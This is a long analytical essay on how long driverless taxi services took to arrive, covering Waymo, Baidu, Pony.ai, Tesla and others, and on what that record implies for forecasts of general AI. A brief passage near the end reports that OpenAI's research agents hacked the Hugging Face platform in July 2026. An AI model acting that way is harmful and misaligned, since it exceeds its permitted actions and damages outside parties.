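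The table counts the years from the start of serious work to the first service open to the public with nobody in the car responsible for driving. Tesla's count starts in 2016, when the company began fitting all its cars with hardware for full autonomy, although it had sold driver assistance since 2014.

| Developer | Start | First driverless public service | Years between | Money spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
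| Waymo | 2009 | October 2020, near Phoenix | 11 | More than $3bn |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | 2013 | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing | 9 | Not reported separately |
| Zoox | 2014 | September 2025, Las Vegas | 11 | Not reported separately |
| Pony.ai | 2016 | 2023, Beijing and Guangzhou | 7 | Less than about $1.7bn on research |
| Tesla | 2016 | January 2026, Austin | 9 | Not reported separately |
| WeRide | 2017 | By 2025 | 8 | Well under $2.2bn on research |
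| Wayve | 2017 | None yet | More than 9 | More than $1bn raised |

The two Chinese figures are upper limits calculated from recent spending. Pony.ai spent $60 million on research in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *小马智行三季度财报后股价跌约四分之三，净亏损扩大至1.36亿美元* (2026). At that rate, it would have spent about $1.7 billion from its founding to 2023, but it almost certainly spent less in its early years. WeRide spent 465 million yuan, or about $69 million, that quarter, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). Its spending had grown by 47 percent in a year, so its upper limit exceeds its actual spending by more.

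Tesla's accounts don't show how much it has spent on self-driving in total. It spent $2.76 billion on research in the third quarter of 2026 alone, almost as much as Waymo had spent by early 2020, but Tesla's figure also covers humanoid robots, chips and new cars.

Except for Zoox, the late starters took about two to four years less than Waymo to open a driverless service. WeRide began eight years after Waymo and opened its service about five years after Waymo did. Pony.ai also needed perhaps half as much money as Waymo, or less. But the table mostly lists companies that survived. Uber, Argo AI and Apple also started after Waymo, spent billions and never opened a driverless service, so an investor who backed a late starter in 2016 could not have counted on these results.

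Some services were also easier to launch than others. A company that starts on the quiet roads of a development zone, at times and places the city has chosen, needs less reliable software than one that starts in the middle of San Francisco. Wages in China are lower too, so a dollar bought more engineering there.

#### Where the savings came from

Pony.ai's early history suggests that starting later saved time mainly in the first half of the work. The company started a pilot taxi service in Guangzhou in 2018, two years after its founding. Waymo opened its paid service near Phoenix the same year, nine years after it began work. Both services still had safety drivers. Waymo needed two more years to remove them from its public service, and Pony.ai needed about five, partly because it had to wait for Chinese cities to allow it. The late start saved Pony.ai about seven years in building a car that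 could usually drive, but no time in making it reliable enough to drive alone.

Experienced staff probably explain much of that early speed. Peng and his co-founder, Lou Tiancheng, came from Baidu's self-driving team, and WeRide's founder, Tony Han, had been its chief scientist. They already knew which approaches had failed. They could also read a decade of published research, and in 2017 Baidu open-sourced much of its driving software. Waymo had to learn much of this itself.

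Cheaper hardware has affected the size of the fleets more than the date of the first service. The sensors and computers in Pony.ai's seventh-generation system, which turn an ordinary car into a robotaxi, cost 70 percent less than those in the previous generation. Pony.ai was already running driverless taxis when that system arrived, so the savings cannot have brought its first service forward, but they do make it affordable to run thousands of robotaxis.

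Better general AI methods are harder to credit to one side. In November 2026 Baidu introduced Apollo World, which *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) describes as a world model. This is a network that predicts how a scene will change when the car acts, so that the driving software can practise in generated traffic. Baidu is using it to prepare its fleet for other countries, according to *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (Reuters, 2026). Pony.ai trains its software by reinforcement learning in simulation, trying many manoeuvres and keeping those that turn out well. The company argues that copying human drivers teaches only basic skills and that only reinforcement learning in simulation can deal with the rare cases.

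These methods weren't practical in 2009, so they must have saved the newcomers some work, but Waymo also adopted them as they appeared. They help explain why several companies that started in different years could all expand quickly between 2024 and 2026.

### Will Tesla's method scale faster?

Tesla's strongest advantage is that it can build cars, while Waymo has to buy vehicles from other companies and fit them with its own sensors. Tesla's Texas factory has equipment to make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. At full speed, it could build as many cars as Waymo's entire fleet of about 4,500 in two weeks, and the 20,000 Waymo wants by the end of 2027 in two months.

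Tesla also has a business that can pay for the work, including subscriptions from the drivers who supply its data. If its network can drive in unfamiliar places without a detailed map, each new city should need less preparation. Its driverless miles also grew much faster at first than Waymo's, although driverless service was new when Waymo began its own in 2020, and regulators and passengers were already familiar with it by the time Tesla started.

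Tesla, however, has so far expanded much as Waymo did. It opens one mapped-out area at a time and then enlarges it, as it did in December with two suburbs north of Austin. For a while it also stopped its Cybercab service at 11 p.m. Tesla has therefore not yet shown the promised advantage of its method, a car that can work anywhere from the first day. The limits on area and hours do not prove that the software needs them, since a careful company would start small anyway.

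Leaving out lidar also saves less money than it used to. Chinese manufacturers now sell lidars for a few hundred dollars, and Pony.ai cut the cost of its kit while keeping lidar. Leaving it out saves little on a car that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and removes a separate check on the cameras. If a network fails to recognise an overturned lorry in a camera image, the lidar will still detect a solid object.

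A shortage of cars does not seem to be holding Tesla back at present, if hundreds of registered Cybercabs have yet to be seen in service. Tesla has to show that its software is safe enough in each place, staff its remote centres and satisfy regulators. NHTSA has sent it 21 requests about how it certified that a car without a steering wheel or pedals meets federal safety standards. Tesla had logged about two million driverless miles by the end of September, less than 1 percent of what Waymo had logged by June.

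Musk hopes to turn customers' cars into robotaxis with a software update, which would give Tesla a fleet no rival could match, but many of those cars may not be able to run the software. Musk told shareholders that the older computer chip in about 4 million Teslas has a hardware fault, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Tesla designed the chip to have about a third of its successor's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data, but the fault leaves it with an eighth. Large neural networks need that bandwidth to react in time, and a software update cannot add it.

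## How far did the money shorten the wait, and what else set the pace?

Driverless taxis may have arrived late for reasons that had little to do with software. Regulators had to issue permits, the pandemic stopped road tests, accidents frightened the public, and the cars were expensive. If these causes explain most of the delay, the missed dates are poor evidence of how fast money can solve a hard engineering problem.

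### Did permits hold the cars back?

To charge for driverless rides in California, a company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles and then permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). After getting the deployment permit, it must keep at least one typical car on the state's roads for 30 days before it can apply to the CPUC. Waymo applied on 12 December 2022 and received approval almost eight months later, on 10 August 2023, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023).

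San Francisco's transport agencies objected to the application because robotaxis had blocked traffic, though most of the incidents they had recorded did not involve Waymo. They wanted the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in set steps. The CPUC's staff decided that these were policy objections, which are not grounds for a protest under its rules.

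The wait cost Waymo fares, but its cars stayed on the road. Waymo already had a permit for free driverless rides, which the California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* dates to November 2022, and it could carry people anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise had tighter limits at first. Its 2022 permit for paid driverless rides covered 30 cars on selected streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph and not in bad weather, according to the commission's *CPUC Issues First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Permit*.

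Arizona required much less. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required "no special permits or licensing". From March 2018, a company that wanted to run cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the cars met the legal requirements, according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center, a US government website.

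Permits do not appear to have been the main brake on driverless taxis in Phoenix. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public there in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the 2018 order. A few hundred customers had been riding without a safety driver since the summer of 2019, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. But Waymo (2020) disclosed that only 5 to 10 percent of its rides in 2020 had been driverless before the public launch. Waymo chose to keep someone in the driver's seat on the other rides, although Arizona would have let it run those without a driver too.

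Texas was at least as permissive. No Texas law banned driverless cars before 2017, and Google had been testing in Austin since 2015, but some manufacturers were wary because the law didn't mention the technology, according to Roads & Bridges' *AUTOMATED VEHICLES* (2017). The state then passed a law that explicitly allowed cars to operate "with or without a human operator" from 1 September 2017. According to the House Research Organization's *SB 2205* (2017), the car had to carry a data recorder, meet federal standards, have ordinary insurance and be able to obey traffic laws. The law also barred cities and state agencies from adding rules. Representatives of Waymo and General Motors testified for the bill.

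The magazine Governing pointed out in 2018 that companies did not even have to tell Texas that their cars were on the road. The state has required authorisation only since 28 May 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Yet when Argo began driverless trips in Austin in 2022, almost five years after the law took effect, it carried only employees. Waymo's public service reached Austin in 2025 and Dallas in February 2026.

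The comparison is imperfect because companies choose cities for business reasons. The long wait in Dallas therefore does not prove that the software was unready until 2026. Most of the American engineers worked in California, and strict rules there could have slowed software development for every state. But California allowed tests with safety drivers throughout, and a company that wanted looser rules could move its cars to Arizona, as Uber did in December 2016.

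Law has more effect on where the taxis can go next. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's survey of state laws, *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), lists 21 states that in July allowed the general use of driverless cars from the first day. New York and Massachusetts allowed only tests with a licensed driver on board, so even a company with working technology could not legally have run a driverless taxi in Manhattan or Boston that month. Rules can also tighten after a service opens. After robotaxis blocked ambulances and other first responders, Texas now requires emergency response plans and stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

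### The pandemic

In March 2020, Argo, Aurora, Cruise, Pony.ai and Waymo suspended tests that needed a person in the car, IEEE Spectrum reported. Cruise laid off nearly 8 percent of its staff that May, though it told Vanian it had "billions in the bank".

The suspension came too late to explain the forecasts that had failed by 2019. It also cannot have delayed Waymo's first driverless service by more than about seven months, the time between March and the launch in October. The pandemic may even have helped the launch, because people trying to avoid contact with strangers welcomed a taxi without a driver, as The Nation Thailand's *Waymo to launch fully driverless service to the public* (2020) noted.

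The pandemic shrank Waymo's service for a while. Waymo planned to bring back cars with a safety driver, which would have let it serve more people over a larger area, once it had fitted a barrier between the front and back seats. Investors' priorities also changed. Steven Shladover wrote in Scientific American that interest had been moving from taxis to freight before the pandemic, and that the move accelerated during it.

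### Public fear

The motorists' association AAA has regularly asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reported that the share who would be afraid fell from 78 percent in early 2017 to 63 percent that December. In April 2018, a few weeks after Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, it was back to 73 percent. A year later it was still 71 percent, according to AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). The crash reversed most of the 2017 drop in fear.

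Attitudes have not improved much since then, although the cars have. In AAA's 2025 survey, 13 percent of respondents said they would trust a self-driving car, compared with 15 percent in 2022, according to the car-pricing site Kelley Blue Book, and 53 percent said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the small change since 2022 could be chance. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis had declined over those six years.

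Waymo's weekly rides nevertheless grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025. A taxi company can grow without most people's trust if it has enough willing customers to keep its cars busy, and Waymo has usually had more than it could serve. In Dallas alone, Waymo says it carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list in about the first five months of service.

People who have ridden in self-driving cars are much more comfortable with them. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. About 7 percent had ridden in a self-driving car, and 72 percent of those riders said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. Part of this gap must exist because nervous people are less likely to ride in one.

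Fear can still slow a company by influencing governments. Three in four people in the same survey thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and people who had ridden in the cars were just as likely to want some form of local oversight. But regulators made their most damaging decision in 2023, when they suspended Cruise's permit after a serious injury and Cruise's failure to disclose what its car had done, and better public relations would not have fixed either problem.

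### The cost of a car and a ride

No operator publishes the full cost of a driverless ride, but the cost of the vehicle is easy to estimate. A car that gives about 24 rides a day, as Waymo's do in California, would provide almost 44,000 rides in five years. At the prices Sacra gives, $50,000 to $175,000, buying the car adds between $1.14 and $4 to the cost of each ride. That excludes charging, cleaning, repairs, depots and remote staff.

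A private owner would get much less use from the same car. A family that makes four trips a day would spread $175,000 over 7,300 trips in five years, or $24 a trip. Shladover expected the sensors and computers to stay expensive, and argued that this favours taxis that work all day over private cars driven for an hour or two a day.

Cost therefore helps to explain why nobody sold the self-driving cars that Nissan and others promised, but it explains less about why self-driving taxis arrived late. Waymo's parent company could afford expensive cars, and Waymo needed only a few hundred of them for its first service. High costs mattered more to the owners of Argo and Cruise, who gave up because they did not expect a profit soon enough.

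### A simple model of money and time

These outside causes seem to have delayed Waymo's first driverless service by months rather than years. Waymo spent most of the eleven years building the system and making it reliable. When would the service have opened if companies had spent half as much money on that work, or twice as much?

The answer depends on how the work divides. A serial step has to wait for an earlier result, so extra people cannot do it at the same time. Parallel work can be shared out and finished sooner. If a project needs S years of serial steps and W years of parallel work for one team, and it has enough money for m equal teams, then it takes

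time = S + W/m.

Computer designers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs on several processors. As an illustration, the table applies it to three imaginary projects that would each take one team 28 years.

| Teams (m) | Years if S = 8, W = 20 | Team-years paid for (S = 8, W = 20) | Years if S = 2, W = 26 | Years if S = 20, W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
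| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 13 | 52 | 8.5 | 22 |
| 16 | 9.25 | 148 | 3.6 | 20.5 |

With S = 8 and W = 20, the first three extra teams save 15 years, and the next twelve save less than four. No budget can bring the time below eight years. The cost also rises quickly, because the company pays every team during the serial steps. With 16 teams, it pays for 148 team-years of labour, including 128 during the eight serial years.

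The model also shows why one company's history isn't enough to determine how much time the money saved. Suppose a company with enough money for four teams takes 11 years. The project could have involved 2 years of serial steps and 36 team-years of parallel work, or 10 years of serial steps and 4 team-years of parallel work. With only one team, the first project would have taken 38 years and the second 14.

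### Which work can be divided?

Much of the visible work can be done in parallel. Ten times as many cars drive a given number of test miles in a tenth of the time. Separate crews can map different cities at once, and thousands of people can label the cars and pedestrians in recordings used to train the software. Once its system worked, Waymo could also expand in several places at the same time. Lambert reports that it expanded in five areas within one week in October 2026.

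| Task | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Driving test miles | Parallel | More cars cover the distance sooner |
| Mapping streets and labelling recordings | Parallel | Crews can work on different places and recordings |
| Finding a rare failure | Partly serial | A large fleet meets it sooner, but engineers must recognise the fault, and some faults appear only after they have fixed others |
| Redesigning the software | Mostly serial | Engineers need to know the cause first |
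| Retesting | Serial in order, parallel in volume | The test has to follow the redesign, but many cars and simulations can run it |
| Waiting for better chips and learning methods | Serial for any one company | Much of the progress comes from other industries and from research |

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks shows that money can do little to speed up some steps that must happen one after another. The trouble began two months after Waymo raised $16 billion, and more than seven months later the company still had no permanent fix. Waymo had to put its first fix on the road before it could learn that the fix was inadequate.

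New services also go through stages in order. Six months after opening in Dallas, Waymo had not started driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it described as the last step before offering freeway rides to customers. Waymo could go through these stages in several cities at once, but it could not skip any of them.

Money can shorten some serial steps, so S is not completely fixed. A simulator can test a redesign overnight on thousands of recorded scenes, and a rich company can design its own chip instead of waiting for one. The formula also leaves out the work of coordinating extra teams, whose engineers may get in each other's way.

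In a more detailed version of the same idea, Perrone assumes that engineers can do part of the testing while they wait for faster computers, but must leave the hardest situations until those computers arrive. In his example, the computers take 15 years and the testing that improves reliability takes 10, of which 7 can overlap with the wait. The remaining 3 years of testing come afterwards, followed by a year of final tests and perhaps 4 years of product engineering and approvals, for a total of 23 years. Doubling the test fleet would halve the testing time but save only 2 years, because the 7 years of early testing already overlap with the wait for computers.

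Perrone chose those numbers to illustrate the method, and the wait for computers is the least convincing of them. He estimates elsewhere that cars need about a thousand times more computing power than they had in 2024, which would take 25 years to arrive. But Waymo's cars were already driving through San Francisco without a driver in 2024.

### Test one: Waymo's spending against its progress

Google spent about $160 million a year on its self-driving project from 2009 to 2015. By early 2020 the total was about $3 billion, so spending after 2015 averaged roughly $460 million a year, almost three times as much. The team went from nothing to a single ride with an empty driver's seat in the first period, then opened a taxi service and later removed its safety drivers in the second.

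These steps are too different to compare, so nobody can say whether Waymo moved three times faster after 2015. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's yearly costs, which rules out a finer comparison.

Money and progress rose together most clearly after 2024. Waymo raised more than 80 percent of its funding from October 2024 onwards and grew from three metropolitan areas to 15. But it had opened to all of San Francisco in June 2024, four months before the first of those large rounds. Investors were funding a system they could see working. Their money sped up the expansion by buying cars and depots for the new cities, but it cannot have caused the earlier success that attracted them.

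### Test two: the other programmes

Money does not seem to have been the main constraint, since the biggest spenders did not finish first. Apple reportedly spent about $10 billion without ever giving the public a ride, and Uber spent about $2.5 billion without ever removing its safety drivers. Pony.ai opened a driverless service after seven years, having spent less than about $1.7 billion on research, roughly half of what Waymo had spent when it opened its own.

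The comparison exaggerates how cheaply the work could have been done, because Pony.ai drew on staff and research that earlier programmes had paid for. Pony.ai also survived, while other small companies ran out of money. One was Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company. Its chief executive partly blamed "exponential increases" in the cost of improving its AI, according to Vanian.

Much of the industry's money also paid for duplicated work. Uber, Argo, Cruise and Apple together account for about $26 billion, or between a third and two-thirds of the estimated spending on the driving problem up to 2025. Each built its own software, collected its own recordings and discovered many of the same faults. Because they repeated so much of each other's work, they add much less to m in the model than their budgets suggest.

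Duplication has some value when nobody knows which approach will work. In 2016 an investor could not have known that Waymo would succeed and Uber would fail. Having several companies try made it more likely that at least one would succeed, but the other companies' efforts did little to speed up Waymo.

Opening a driverless taxi service has had a rough minimum cost. No company in the record has done it for even a few tens of millions of dollars. Beyond the first billion or two, however, extra spending did not decide which company opened first.

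### Test three: after the funding fell

After 2021, investment fell by three-quarters in two years, according to F-Prime's series. This was the closest the industry came to an experiment on the effect of funding. If progress depended closely on the current year's money, it should have slowed sharply.

In 2022, many people thought the industry had failed. Anthony Levandowski, one of its pioneers, guessed in a Bloomberg interview quoted by Jalopnik that the combined revenue of all robotaxi and robo-truck companies was "more like zero" than a million dollars. The Bloomberg article described an emerging view that robotaxis might be decades away.

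Waymo made some of its most important progress over the next two years. In December 2022 it opened a round-the-clock driverless service between downtown Phoenix and a station serving the city's airport, which Waymo (2022) called the only one of its kind in the world. By June 2024 it had also opened its service to everyone in San Francisco.

But Waymo had a rich parent company, so the fall in the industry's funding may have had little effect on its budget. Software also takes years to develop, and the engineers who made the San Francisco service possible may have started work during the boom. A cut in 2022 could have delayed something that Waymo would otherwise have launched in 2025 or 2026, by which time investment had recovered.

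The fall did more damage to companies that needed outside investors, such as Argo. The shortage of money reduced the number of competitors but did not visibly slow the leader.

### Little time saved, or no service without it?

One reading of this record is that the money shortened the wait very little, because driverless taxis took about as long as it took to repeatedly find, fix and retest faults. Tens of billions of dollars went on parallel attempts that mostly failed. The opposite reading is that no city would have a driverless service yet without heavy spending, because somebody had to pay for more than a decade of engineers, sensors and test cars before any passenger paid a fare.

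Waymo's budget gives a rough estimate of how much money shortened the wait. Waymo spent $460 million a year, or about $2.2 billion in total, between the start of 2016 and its public launch in October 2020. If its budget had stayed at the earlier average of $160 million a year, the launch date would have depended on how much of the work after 2015 was serial. If all of it was serial, the launch would still have come in 2020. If all of it was parallel, the same work would have taken almost 14 years, and the launch would have come in late 2029. If serial steps filled half of the actual time, the launch would have come in early 2025.

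On a smaller budget, the first service would have come after December 2026 only if more than two-thirds of the time between 2015 and 2020 had gone on parallel work. That is possible but doesn't fit the history well. Waymo was already testing in Chandler without safety drivers in 2017. It had legal permission and plenty of cars, yet three years later it still put someone at the wheel on most rides. More cars or mapping crews would not have given it much more confidence in the software. The estimate is crude, since Google's spending had probably risen above its average by 2015, but it suggests a smaller budget would have delayed the first service by a few years at most.

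Without large-scale commercial investment, there would very probably be no driverless taxis today. DARPA spent about $7.8 million to run the 2005 race. At that rate, $3 billion would take almost 400 years to spend, and if only a tenth of it paid for parallel work, that tenth would still take nearly 40 years. Two decades of publicly funded research before the contests had got no further than cars that could hold a lane on an open highway, partly because computers were slow.

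Each reading is therefore right about part of the spending. The first few billion dollars, at Waymo and a few others, probably shortened the wait by decades. The tens of billions that followed at rival companies probably brought the first service forward very little, perhaps by less than a year, though they trained engineers and helped to make lidar cheaper. The second estimate is a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Uber or Cruise, but none of the three tests contradicts it.

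Money now makes a bigger difference, because most of the work of opening new cities can be done in parallel. Compton reported simultaneous openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. Six weeks later, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on the same morning. Each new fleet still depends on the same software, so when it could not handle closed freeway lanes, Waymo had to take its cars off freeways in every city at once.

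## What does the case say about when human-level AI will arrive?

Self-driving cars often come up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Sceptics point out that companies spent tens of billions of dollars and more than a decade on a skill most teenagers learn in months, and conclude that AGI is a long way off. Their opponents reply that driving is an unusual task, and that other kinds of AI have since improved much faster than self-driving cars did.

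### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks made the simplest version of the argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, in May 2019. He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before cars that can drive anywhere a person can. He took the date for those cars from Chris Urmson, who had said that driverless cars would spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. That puts their arrival between 2049 and 2069.

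Forecasts for AGI itself varied widely. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37 percent of survey respondents expected it within five to ten years. Eighteen experts in a book by the writer Martin Ford gave an average date of 2099. Brooks, one of the eighteen, answered 2200, but the average without him was still about 2093. Brooks thought even this group was wildly optimistic, because he considered driving a very low bar for general intelligence.

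The argument is that AGI can't arrive before fully autonomous driving. This is true if AGI includes the ability to drive, but it doesn't establish when either will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 can accept the argument and conclude that fully autonomous cars will also exist by then, because the AGI could drive them. Brooks therefore needs separate evidence that driving will take until 2049 or later.

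Urmson's remark is weak evidence for that. In interviews that a reader quoted under the post, he described a gradual phase-in after the first small deployments. Replacing a country's cars takes decades even when the software is ready, so a phase-in can end long after machines first drive as well as people. Brooks replied that the early services would work only in limited areas and that Urmson's range referred to full autonomy. Brooks was right about the services, and no car is fully autonomous today.

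The definition of AGI matters too. Brooks meant a machine with all of a person's abilities, but many forecasts concern only intellectual work. A system could do all of a lawyer's or mathematician's desk work without being able to steer a car at 60 mph. Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis in ten cities, argued in 2023 that driving might be at least as hard as engineering or science. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do better at reasoning, which people find hard, than at perception and movement, which people find easy. If he is right, AI could automate much of science before it can drive everywhere.

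### From a demonstration to a product

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He argued that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, were not yet reliable enough to replace an intern. They could not remember what people told them and were poor at using ordinary software. His estimate was a judgment rather than a calculation. He had followed predictions about AI for some 15 years, thought the remaining problems were difficult but solvable, and said that on average it felt like ten years.

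His time at Tesla shaped that feeling. A good demonstration can be far from a product when failure could do serious harm, which he thought was true of serious software as well as driving. One software mistake could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel put the human standard at about one driving mistake every seven years. An agent that writes code around the clock does seven years of a programmer's work much sooner, so even a very low error rate would produce frequent mistakes.

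Patel also gave several reasons why AI agents might spread faster than cars. Self-driving companies spent much of their time teaching cars to recognise objects and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, and general AI models now have much of that ability. Adapting such a model to a new job might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of this ability the models already had, since they still made many mistakes.

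Software is also cheap to copy. Waymo needs another car to carry more passengers at once, while an AI company needs only more computing time. Karpathy agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. But he still expected law, insurance and public opinion to slow AI down, and suspected that AI services would have an equivalent of Waymo's remote staff.

The last difference is computing power. A car has to react in a fraction of a second using an onboard computer. Suppose an electric car drains a 55 kWh battery in ten hours of city driving, an average of 5.5 kW. A 100-watt computer adds about 2 percent to that. Ten computers would add 18 percent, and a hundred would use almost twice as much power as the rest of the car. Carmakers therefore can't copy the simplest way of improving a language model, which is to make it much bigger.

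### If AGI is close, where are the cars?

Sceptics in online debates often ask why, if AGI is close, cars can't already drive everywhere. One argued in late 2025 that Tesla had ideal conditions for testing whether a neural network with enough data would learn to drive anywhere, and that because it had not learned, people should expect the same methods to disappoint in other complicated work. The same sceptic thought Waymo's prospects were poor because it had only about 2,000 cars. A year later Waymo had more than twice as many, and Tesla had taken its employees out of the front seats of its Austin taxis. The forecast about Waymo now looks too pessimistic, though neither company has full autonomy.

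People often reply that the slow progress of cars is evidence about an old method, because the cars' software was made of separate modules and hand-written rules, whereas a language model is a single network that learns from examples. This explains Uber's troubles better than Tesla's. Tesla switched to one large network in early 2024 and still needed about two years to run taxis without employees on board in a single city.

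Another reply compares the cars' computing power with the brain's. One AGI sceptic estimated that matching a human brain would take 10^20 to 10^21 calculations per second. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, a human-level driver needs at least 10^19. Self-driving cars had roughly 10^14 in 2023, a hundred thousand times less. If these figures are right, it is surprising that the cars could drive at all, and their failures reveal little about what much larger computers can do.

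The sceptic answered that cars managed with so little because they had learned to drive only on streets that engineers had mapped and simulated. A person can drive in an unfamiliar country after a few minutes of adjusting. The sceptic added that a program can learn the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, because a computer can simulate the board exactly and determine who won. Nobody can simulate traffic exactly, and learning from crashes does real damage. This second point helps predict which jobs AI will learn soonest. Programming resembles Go more than driving does, because a computer can run a program and check many of the results automatically.

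Christiano made a similar distinction. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the hard part is never failing in the rare dangerous ones. Few jobs are like that: programmers write tests and correct their mistakes before anyone relies on the code, and a scientist can gain more from one good idea than she loses from many failed experiments. Christiano therefore thought it was a mistake to expect the need for reliability to hold back every use of AI as much as it held back cars.

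Losing his bets taught him that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than he would have guessed from test scores. In July 2023 he gave a 30 percent chance to transformative AI within ten years, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He had spent thousands of hours on that question, far more than on cars. The AGI researchers he most respected thought 30 percent was too low for transformative AI by 2033, whereas people who worked on self-driving cars had thought it was too high for ten cities by 2023.

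### What has happened since

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within three months. In November 2025 he wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote 80 percent of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he had hardly typed a line of code since December. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes an agent that took 30 minutes to build a video analysis tool, which he said would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

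He was still concerned about reliability. He advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk", because agents made wrong assumptions and kept building on them without checking. He had changed his mind about how useful the agents were, but a useful coding agent is still well short of AGI.

Programming then changed quickly across the industry. By July 2026, AI models could complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in early 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code by the end of that year. Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing 80 percent of the company's code by July 2026 and over 90 percent in September, according to a securities filing. The prediction came true about nine months late, at a company with a strong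 incentive to use its own product. Musk first predicted complete autonomy for 2017, and it has still not arrived.

Research is harder to hand over than programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the gain may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

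Performance varies widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Wiblin describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and says models still struggle with complex work of this kind. He considers the gap between tidy and messy tasks one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

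Karpathy's comparison with driving suggests that small errors should add up over a long task. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. A rate of 46 percent on three-hour tasks would become 21 percent on six-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35 percent of tasks of about that length. For March, the same calculation gives 5 percent, and the actual figure was 13 percent. Either the agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, or researchers gave them easier long tasks.

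An agent that completes 46 percent of its tasks can save a researcher a lot of time, whereas a taxi that completed 46 percent of its trips would be useless. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day. If four agents each had an independent 46 percent chance of completing the same task, at least one would succeed 91 percent of the time. This helps only if the researcher can tell which attempt worked, and checking can be slow. The day after OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

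Some software failures are more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Karpathy was right that the damage from software can spread a long way. But OpenAI's researchers kept using agents after the hack, and in October the average researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. By contrast, California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road within about three weeks of one serious injury.

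Robotaxis have grown more slowly than some optimists expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, compared them to an epidemic in its first weeks, when the numbers are small but growing exponentially. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, his reply to the October 2025 interview, he cited a projection that Waymo would give perhaps 1.5 million rides a week by the end of 2026. Waymo probably gave no more than about 630,000 a week in September 2026, so it would have to more than double that in three months to meet the projection.

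| What happened by late 2026 | Whose view it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of Anthropic's code | Christiano and Patel | Programmers can test code before using it, and software is cheap to copy |
| Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks | Karpathy on reliability | More than half of the attempts still failed or needed help |
| That rate doubled in seven months | People who expect AGI sooner | Progress was faster than a decade of steady work suggests |
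| AI struggled to manage a shop | Karpathy and the forum sceptics | Messy work has many unusual situations and no automatic check |
| No car had full autonomy | Brooks on driving | Robotaxis still worked only within set limits |
| AI could do a day's programming before it could drive everywhere | Christiano against Brooks | Driving may be a harder test than many kinds of intellectual work |

### How far should one case move a forecast?

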